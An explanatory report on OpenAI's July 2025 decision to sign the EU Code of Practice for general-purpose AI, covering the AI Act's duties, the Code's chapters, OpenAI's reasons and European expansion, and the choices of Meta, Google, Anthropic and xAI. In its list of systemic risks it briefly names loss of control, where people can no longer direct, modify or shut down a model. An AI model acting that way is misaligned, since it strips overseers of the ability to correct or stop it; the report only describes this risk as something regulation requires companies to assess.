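# OpenAI's July 2025 Decision to Sign the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

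## What is the Code of Practice, and what does signing it do?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop AI models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), published it on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI announced the next day that it would sign. The Code accompanies a binding law, the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and gives companies one way to show that they comply with it. How much OpenAI took on by signing therefore depends on what the Act already required.

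### The law behind the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts began to apply on different dates. Its rules on general-purpose AI models bind any company, called a provider, that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers both inside and outside the EU.

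The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways of entering the market: a programming interface, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app. Free products count too. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model there. Even a developer that supplies a model only to a customer abroad counts as its provider once that customer sells a product built on it in the EU, unless the developer has clearly ruled out EU use. OpenAI offers Europeans both ChatGPT and a programming interface, so it is plainly covered. (The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.)

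The law classifies models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a model is legally presumed to carry "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The provider must then notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but pointing to its safeguards will not help, because the Commission considers that a highly capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating.

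Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them;
- give information about the model to companies that build products on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts four: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure, both digitally and physically. OpenAI has these duties as well as those in Article 53, which broadly concern what went into a model.

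### Who wrote it

Both articles are short and general. The Act provides for codes of practice to supply the detail, and the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write this one. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Companies (including OpenAI), academics, civil society groups and copyright holders commented on the drafts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports over 1,000 participants. A later Commission Q&A reports over 1,400, along with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

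The code was finished more than two months after the 2 May 2025 deadline set by Article 56 of the Act. In November 2024 the Commission still expected drafting to run until April, according to a notice carried by IEU Monitoring (2024). The final version appeared on 10 July, after months of negotiations and only three weeks before the legal duties began to apply, as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

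Experts drafted the Safety and Security chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the rules to frontier models.

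### What the three chapters ask

Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, reports twelve commitments across the three chapters. Ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, so the other two chapters are brief.

Transparency under the Code mostly involves documentation, and a signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form for each model. The law firm AKD lists the three transparency measures in its *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*: drawing up the documentation and keeping it current, providing relevant information from it, and ensuring the quality, integrity and security of that information.

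Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers must recognise and respect the signals copyright holders use to reserve their rights. Kennedys, another law firm, also lists technical safeguards to stop a model from reproducing protected works in an infringing way, a ban on infringing uses in the company's terms, and a contact point for complaints. The last of the Article 53 duties, the public summary of training content, has a separate Commission template outside the Code.

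The Safety and Security chapter is where a signature costs a company like OpenAI real work. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four systemic risks that every signatory of the chapter must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
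- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

These are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights.

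The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and limit these risks. For each of the four, it defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

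The company writes the acceptance criteria itself, which is probably the most important thing to know about the chapter. The chapter sets no fixed level of biological or cyber capability at which a model must stay off the market. Instead, the company must explain its decisions to the AI Office. It must send the full Framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the time a model goes on sale, it must also send a Model Report, which contains a detailed justification for the release, the results of relevant evaluations with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from outside evaluators. A company acting in good faith can deliver most of the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first.

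So much depends on whether the AI Office has people who can read these reports critically. The chapter's drafters had doubts about this, and in their statement they called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for much faster and better-paid recruitment. The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

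The rules on incident reporting leave less to judgement. A company has two days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain breaches of fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even if the company has only a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause.

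### What a signature changes

To sign the code, a provider has a senior executive complete a form and email it to the AI Office. This signals the provider's "intent to adhere", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* says there is no deadline for signing and that a company may withdraw its signature at any time. A provider can also leave out chapters, as Elon Musk's xAI did, but it must then prove compliance with the corresponding duties some other way.

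The duties themselves bind everyone. OpenAI would have had to meet Articles 53 and 55 had it refused to sign, and the Commission's position is that the Code adds nothing to them. What differs is how a company proves that it complies:

1. A signatory follows the Code and points to it. The Commission then concentrates on monitoring whether the company does what the Code asks.
2. A non-signatory must comply by "other adequate means". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission's suggested method is a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

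This makes the Code hard to escape altogether, since a company that rejects it may still end up measuring itself against it.

The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. According to its FAQ, companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about how those companies operate. For a company that releases models often, these requests could take up significant staff time and cause delays, although the Commission has not estimated how much.

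Signing provides limited legal certainty, because a signatory that follows the Code faithfully could still, in principle, be in breach of the Act. The Code's opening pages include a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume a company complies, for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that are eventually meant to replace the Code. CSET is therefore mistaken when it describes signatories as having that presumption. EU legislators made the same point in 2026, writing in the preamble to a regulation amending the AI Act that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and carry no such presumption.

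Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission may, but does not have to, treat commitments that a company has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor.

The Commission also promised signatories leniency for the first year. In its Q&A on the Code, it says it will not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they do not carry out all of them immediately. In its FAQ on signing, it says only that it will not "necessarily" do so. The difference mattered little in practice, because the Commission had no power to take enforcement action against anyone until 2 August 2026.

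### The timetable

Before signatories could rely on the Code, it had to pass an adequacy assessment, a formal check that following it is a suitable way to show compliance. The original Act gave this task to the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. Digital Policy Alert dates the positive result to 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms both the Commission and the Board found the Code adequate.

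| Date | What happened or applies |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | Adequacy confirmed |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The last row gives OpenAI two extra years for older models such as o3, which it released in April 2025.

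None of these dates has moved. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed other parts of the Act when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement was due to begin. Rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the general-purpose rules stayed on schedule, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, also told its members that the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement applied from 2 August 2026.

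The amendment made two smaller changes to the Code's legal setting. The Commission alone now judges whether codes are adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission also can no longer give a code general validity across the Union by approving it through a formal legal act, which removes one way the Code could have come to apply to companies that never signed it.

A third change made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office can inspect those systems and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers are in addition to the rules for the models themselves, and signing the Code gives no protection against these powers.

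## What did OpenAI announce, why, and how did it fit its European expansion?

OpenAI published two texts about the Code on 11 July 2025, which differ in tone and slightly in substance. In the longer one, a blog post titled *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company announced that it would sign the Code and launched a campaign to expand in Europe. The other is an update at the top of *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, a 2024 explainer for customers.

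### An intention and a decision

In the blog post, OpenAI announced an "intention to sign" the Code, provided that the AI Board approved the current version in its adequacy assessment. In the primer, OpenAI announced an unconditional "decision to sign" the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

The two wordings are compatible. OpenAI had apparently decided to sign, but the assessment was still to come, and the AI Office did not invite providers to sign until 17 July, as the European Commission announced that day. OpenAI lost little by setting this condition, because a Code that failed the assessment would have been of little use as evidence of compliance. The words "current version" also let OpenAI back out if the text changed at the last minute.

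The European Commission confirmed OpenAI's signature on 1 August, when it published the first list of signatories. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) names OpenAI among them, and Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, counted 26 companies. The Commission lists OpenAI as a signatory of the full Code but does not give dates for individual signatures.

In its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), a set of policy proposals, OpenAI calls itself the first US-based AI developer to sign the code. On 11 July, MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described it as the second leading AI company to agree to sign, after France's Mistral. That supports the claim that OpenAI was the first leading US developer to commit, but the Commission's list doesn't show which company's form arrived first.

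OpenAI also took part in drafting the Code, though it is hard to tell how much it contributed. In the primer, OpenAI says it participated in the Code's "elaboration" and that its safety work helped inform the text. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), it says it "contributed to and endorsed" the Code. But independent experts wrote the Code, and OpenAI was one of more than a thousand participants. None of these texts identifies a passage that OpenAI proposed or opposed.

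### The reasons OpenAI gave

The clearest reason OpenAI signed was legal compliance. In its primer, OpenAI calls signing "a concrete step in our broader compliance plan". It had been expecting to use a code for about a year before it saw the final one. In the primer's original text of July 2024, OpenAI told customers that providers of general-purpose models would be able to rely on a code of practice, and that it looked forward to working with the AI Office on the details. In September 2024 it also signed up to the core commitments of the EU AI Pact, which were to adopt an AI governance strategy, map high-risk uses as far as feasible, and promote AI literacy among staff.

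In the same update, OpenAI promises European customers "continuity, reliability, and trust as regulations take effect". It doesn't say what might have interrupted its service, but a business that builds a product on one of its models would want to know that the model will stay available and come with the documentation the Act requires. In the blog post, OpenAI says, without giving figures, that EU member states are among its top markets worldwide for subscribers, developers and business customers, so it has a lot to protect there.

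A third reason is that the Code fits what OpenAI already does. In both texts the company says that signing "reinforces" its existing safety and transparency measures, and lists them:

- the Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025;
- system cards, which describe what a new model can do and which risks OpenAI tested for;
- a public website with the results of safety evaluations;
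- a network of outside experts who try to make the models misbehave;
- the Model Spec, a public description of how the models should behave.

In the blog post, OpenAI claims to have signed both the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and what it calls the "Seoul Framework" of May 2024. The first claim is wrong, because the Bletchley Declaration was a statement by governments. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, with New Zealand joining in October 2024, but no companies.

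The Seoul half of the claim is correct. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records promises by AI organisations rather than states, and OpenAI was one of the original companies to make them. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks, which is much closer to the commitments in the Code. The mistake about Bletchley therefore overstates OpenAI's record only slightly. The claim does not appear in the primer update.

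The last reason has little to do with compliance. OpenAI wrote that it was launching a European AI infrastructure campaign, "using the Code as a springboard", but didn't explain how this would work. The Code's commitments concern documentation, copyright and risk management, and none of them would speed up the construction of data centres. OpenAI came closest to an explanation when it asked the EU for the "long-term certainty and visibility" that investors need, which suggests that settled rules make it easier to commit capital. This is plausible, but it would be true of any stable set of rules.

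OpenAI's blog post never mentions copyright, the subject of one of the three chapters the company was agreeing to sign. OpenAI does ask the EU to assess how its rules might affect "the availability of AI's raw materials, including energy and training data". This is probably in part a request about copyright law, one of the main legal limits on training data, although OpenAI could also mean data protection law. A year later, OpenAI again left out copyright when it described the Code as a shared framework for "transparency, safety, and security".

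### From the Code to the campaign

OpenAI devoted much of the blog post to Europe's economy. It complained that "too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation" and wrote that it was time to "flip the script" and let innovators innovate and builders build. OpenAI reconciled this complaint with signing a regulator's voluntary code by treating the Code as the end of the rule-writing phase. Europe could then move on to its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's April 2025 programme for expanding computing capacity, skills and the use of AI.

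OpenAI also wrote that compliance must be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for homegrown start-ups and smaller businesses. OpenAI would gain from that too, since some of these firms are its customers. It names Parloa and Pigment, which use its technology in their products. By January 2026 it was asking for broader changes. In the Blueprint, it proposed a one-year mission to align definitions and thresholds across EU digital law, and warned that "Europe must not stand in its own way".

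OpenAI urged the AI Board, and the member states it represents, to embrace a unified European AI strategy built on the Code and the Action Plan. The Board was about to assess the Code, and OpenAI planned to meet the same governments over the summer and autumn to discuss data centres, schools and public services.

In May 2025, before the Code was finished, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments. It planned ten initial projects, which it would fund jointly with the governments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane traced the idea to the Paris AI summit, where several countries had expressed interest in a version of Stargate, the company's American data centre project. In June, OpenAI (2025) urged the Commission and key member states to be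 ambitious about "gigafactories", the very large AI computing sites that the EU wanted to build. In its July post, OpenAI turned these efforts into a "European Rollout" with five strands.

### Results inside the EU

**Data centres.** OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had submitted expressions of interest in joining consortiums for the gigafactories. The call for tenders did not open until 30 July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). It offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money for up to seven sites. The EU can give up to €500 million to each of the four smaller projects and up to €1 billion to each of the three larger ones, and member states will match these sums. The money will buy computing time for the EU and participating states.

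The original deadline was 12 November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was moved to 3 December 2026 for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. OpenAI therefore had no gigafactory from this programme by early December 2026. The consortium in Stan's report consists of Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has joined another. An American company is also an awkward fit for the programme, which the Commission justifies partly by Europe's reliance on non-EU countries for over 80% of key digital products, services and infrastructure.

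**Education.** This strand has the clearest results. OpenAI says in the Blueprint that about 20,000 secondary school students and 3,000 teachers in Estonia gained access to ChatGPT Edu, its chatbot for schools and universities, from September 2025. Greece began a pilot in selected upper-secondary schools. But OpenAI was already working with Estonia's government when it announced that it would sign the Code, so signing can't have led to that partnership.

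OpenAI's largest government partnership in Europe is in Germany. In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP (2025) announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public administrations and research institutions that would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP platform built on Microsoft's technology. SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 AI processors (GPUs), and the partners planned to launch the service in 2026. It is unclear whether public employees were using it by December. In May 2026, OpenAI also started an EU Cyber Action Plan. OpenAI says it has worked with EU and national agencies under the plan to equip defenders with its most advanced cybersecurity models.

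In July 2025, OpenAI expressed interest in helping willing governments raise national funds to invest in AI start-ups. Six months later, OpenAI named no such fund in its Blueprint. It instead promised start-up accelerators and free AI training, supported by Booking.com, for 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses.

OpenAI and the lobby group Allied for Startups held the hackathon as planned in Brussels on 23 September 2025, according to their *Hacktivate AI* (2025). OpenAI's event page, also titled *Hacktivate AI* (2025), advertised a keynote by Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. The 65 participants, who included officials from EU institutions and national governments, produced 20 policy ideas.

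OpenAI published the ideas on 6 October, days before the Commission was due to present its strategy for AI adoption. OpenAI's *Accelerating AI adoption in Europe* (2025) notes that simplification was a recurring theme, and one proposal was titled "Relentless Harmonisation". Another proposal, a personal training account for workers, reappeared in January among the recommendations in OpenAI's Blueprint. The event therefore gave OpenAI policy proposals that it could present as the work of a wider group.

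### Norway and the United Kingdom

OpenAI's two most prominent European data centre projects were outside the EU, and neither has gone to plan.

On 31 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the list of signatories, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with the developer Nscale and the investment group Aker. Reuters' *OpenAI to build its first European data centre in Norway, with partners* (2025) describes a $1 billion facility near Narvik, due to open in 2026 with 100,000 Nvidia processors. OpenAI planned to take about half the capacity as a customer rather than an owner, but it never concluded the deal. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity originally meant for OpenAI, including more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI may still use the site, as Techzine's *OpenAI scales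 back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that it will lease the capacity through Microsoft, which is cheaper.

In the same month, on 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK. It had announced the project in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, starting with 8,000 GPUs in north-east England and possibly growing to 31,000. OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) adds that the company was reining in its spending before a planned stock market listing.

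OpenAI didn't specify which regulation it meant in the quoted statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) points to the UK's rules on AI and copyright. If that is right, OpenAI's concern about the supply of training data had by then become a reason to hold back investment, at least in Britain. Energy is the better documented obstacle. *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026) reports that industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in the United States or Norway. It also reports that by September George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI for Countries, was looking for data centre partners in Canada.

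### Why did OpenAI sign?

OpenAI may have signed the Code as a commercial and diplomatic move, to win goodwill from governments it wanted as partners. No coverage at the time seems to have argued that this was its only motive. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* comes closest, reporting that OpenAI saw the Code as both a workable way to meet EU rules and a way to grow in the region. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches Stargate In Europe With Norwegian Deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to expand in a market with far stricter regulation and more scepticism about Silicon Valley. Those conditions gave OpenAI a reason to look cooperative.

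The other reading is that signing was ordinary compliance. OpenAI itself is the main proponent of this view, which it puts forward in the primer. The company has an interest in being believed, but the circumstances support its account. The Act bound OpenAI whether or not it signed, and signing promised an easier way to show compliance. OpenAI had also told its customers in 2024 that it expected to be able to rely on a code of practice.

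The timing is harder to explain by compliance alone. OpenAI gained no legal advantage by announcing its plans one day after the Code was published, before the Board had approved it or the AI Office had invited signatures. It did gain a reputation for moving early, which it has used since. It cited its endorsement of the Code when it published the hackathon's proposals, and in the Blueprint it mentioned being the first US signatory shortly before describing its partnerships with governments.

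Still, there is no evidence that the signature won OpenAI any business. OpenAI for Countries, the work in Estonia and the expressions of interest in gigafactories all came before the announcement, and the setbacks in Norway and Britain had more to do with costs than with goodwill. My best guess is that compliance explains most of the decision to sign, while the expansion explains why OpenAI announced it so early and in such a post. The two texts are good evidence of how OpenAI wanted European governments and customers to see the signature, but weak evidence of motive, because a company could have published the same words whether it signed purely for legal reasons or mainly to win contracts.

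## How did OpenAI's choice compare with those of Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?

Five American developers of advanced AI models took a public position on the Code between 11 and 31 July 2025. OpenAI was the first, and Meta was the only one to refuse outright.

| Company | Date of statement | Chapters signed | Main reason given | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | All three | A way to comply with the AI Act that fits its existing safety work | None about a particular measure; wants simpler rules for small firms |
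| Meta | 18 July | None | Not applicable | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the AI Act |
| Anthropic | 21 July | All three | Advances transparency, safety and accountability | None about a particular measure; wants standards to stay flexible |
| Google | 30 July | All three | Hopes to give Europeans access to good AI tools | Copyright, slower approvals, trade secrets |
| xAI | 31 July | Safety and Security only | Supports AI safety | Other parts harm innovation; copyright rules go too far |

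France's Mistral had already committed when OpenAI made its announcement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed "to read the documents", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Microsoft later signed the full code.

### The arguments for signing

Anthropic based its case mostly on the Safety and Security chapter. It had already called for rules that make AI companies document how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, and it wrote that the Code sets a baseline for doing so. It also pointed out that the frameworks the Code requires build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. Like OpenAI, Anthropic presented the Code as an extension of its existing practice.

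Anthropic asked only for flexibility in how the AI Office applies the Code, and didn't ask for any measure to be removed. It had revised its own policy several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which actors one of its security standards covers. It argued that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks named in the Code, and that bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, should help develop the methods.

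Google was less enthusiastic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was better for innovation than the first version, but it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe. The dangers it named were departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes that Google still signed without opting out of anything.

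Google signed after months of complaints, so its signature is weak evidence that it liked the Code. In February, an executive at its parent company, Alphabet, said that the draft's provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far, according to Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that Google was also among several companies that wanted a grace period for complying with the Code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) gives a more likely reason for signing, which is that many companies protested but preferred signing to the risk of non-compliance or a damaged reputation.

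xAI signed only the part it agreed with. In a post on X, which Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, it called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It didn't name a specific measure. Workload is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because the chapter xAI accepted is by far the most demanding of the three.

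### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign. He wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). At a Meta event in Brussels in February, Kaplan had already called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models (Agence Europe, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*, 2025).

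Meta could have signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of chapters. Kaplan didn't explain why Meta rejected the Safety and Security chapter too.

Kaplan named no measure when he claimed that the Code goes beyond the Act, so his claim is hard to test as a whole. Copyright is the best part to test, since Google, xAI and CCIA Europe, a lobby group that represents Meta among others, all complained about it. CCIA Europe claimed the copyright section had become worse and included measures "outside the [AI] Act's remit", according to Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*.

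Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting any rights that copyright holders have reserved. The Copyright chapter, reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu, turns this into five measures. Some are mainly practical steps for meeting the Article's requirements. For example, a signatory's web crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid.

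Other measures have no counterpart in the Article's wording. A signatory must:

- put its whole policy in a single document and make people in the company responsible for it;
- keep its crawlers away from websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- let copyright holders complain electronically, and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time.

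Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* describes the named responsibility and the complaints mechanism as tightening the legal duty. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final version also added a requirement that documentation for open-source models tell users that copyright-infringing uses are prohibited. That would affect Meta, which has released many open models, but it is not a heavy burden.

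Meta therefore has a point about the text. The European Commission replied that the Code "does not impose obligations", which is legally correct, since Meta was free to refuse and did. The reply is less convincing in practice, because even a company that refuses may have to measure itself against the Code. The industry was divided, and BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, thought the final version was better aligned with the scope of the Act.

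Signing the code leaves some legal uncertainty. The Copyright chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and signatories must check how each member state has implemented that law. Companies and regulators could also disagree about what counts as an "appropriate and proportionate" safeguard against infringing output.

But the same copyright law applies to Meta, which must also work out on its own what the AI Office will accept. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry, an Irish firm, saw this as a problem for companies outside the Code. Refusing to sign probably left Meta less certain about the AI Act than signing would have.

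### The "Stop the Clock" letter

Kaplan also cited a letter, made public on 3 July 2025, in which European business leaders asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models, to give companies time to comply and the EU time to simplify its rules.

The letter gives Meta little support because it was written before the release of the final Code, which Meta rejected. Its signatories objected to the timetable and to overlapping EU rules, and complained that the Code "has yet to be released". Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, signed the letter and later the Code, so they evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

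Kaplan also seems to have got some of the names wrong. TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reproduces the claim that 44 of Europe's largest businesses had signed, including Bosch, Siemens and SAP. The EU AI Champions Initiative, the business group that published the letter, lists 58 names, but Bosch and SAP are not among them. It lists Siemens Energy, a separate company, and not Siemens. (The list may have changed since July 2025.)

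Parloa and Pigment, the two start-ups that OpenAI praised in its announcement eight days later, are also on it. OpenAI promised in that post to keep supporting such companies' concerns, but it did not join their call for a pause.

The Commission rejected the request the day after the letter appeared. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press conference, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). The companies got part of what they wanted a year later, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

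### One duty, three companies

Suppose a Spanish newspaper uses robots.txt to keep AI companies' crawlers away from its articles. OpenAI, xAI and Meta must all have a copyright policy for respecting this reservation, but because they made different choices about the code, each would demonstrate compliance to the AI Office differently.

**OpenAI** has promised to use crawlers that read and follow the file. It must put this and the chapter's other measures in a single policy document, and it can point to the Code to explain why the policy is adequate. The chapter sets no deadline for sending the document to the AI Office and only encourages companies to publish a summary. The Office is mainly concerned with whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

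**xAI** has made no promise about robots.txt under the Code. It must tell the AI Office what its crawlers do and explain how this satisfies Article 53, for instance with a gap analysis against the chapter it declined to sign. The European Commission states that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for that subject, so xAI's signature on the safety chapter does not help it here.

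**Meta** has to make the same case as xAI on copyright, and must also make one for technical documentation and, for its most advanced models, systemic risk.

xAI and Meta do gain some freedom. If the newspaper complains, OpenAI has to deal with the complaint under the procedure in the Code. xAI and Meta could argue that an adequate policy doesn't need such a procedure, because Article 53 never mentions one. It is unclear whether the AI Office would agree.

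The three companies are otherwise in the same position. Each must publish a summary of its training content using the Commission's template. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that this is mandatory even though the Code is voluntary. The newspaper can also sue any of them. If a company trains on articles that an unrelated firm had already scraped, the Code's crawling commitments don't cover the scraping, although copyright law still does.

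### What set OpenAI apart

The clearest difference was OpenAI's speed. Within a day of the Code's publication, Meta and Google were still studying it, and an OpenAI spokesman had said that OpenAI was too, according to Stieffatre's report. OpenAI committed a week before the Commission published its guidelines on the scope of the rules. Anthropic committed three days after the guidelines came out, and Google did so in the week the duties began to apply.

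OpenAI signed every chapter, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected to any particular measure, and neither company's post mentions copyright, the subject that most bothered Google and xAI. But OpenAI's general complaint about European regulation was sharper than anything in Anthropic's post.

All three full signatories in the table also made an economic argument. Anthropic cited the same AI Continent Action Plan as OpenAI, and an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. It also named European users: the drug company Novo Nordisk, the legal technology firm Legora and the European Parliament. Google's figure for the potential gain was €1.4 trillion a year by 2034.

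Only OpenAI announced a programme with its decision, offering governments specific projects on data centres, schools and start-up funds. Anthropic used the occasion to argue that safety rules and economic growth are compatible.

### Who has signed by now

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code. They include four of the largest technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM) and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven are Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve, Domyn, Fastweb, Pleias, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, WRITER and ServiceNow. The Commission listed xAI separately, still for the Safety and Security chapter only. That makes 22 companies, down from 26 on the first list, as reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission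 does not explain the drop on its page.

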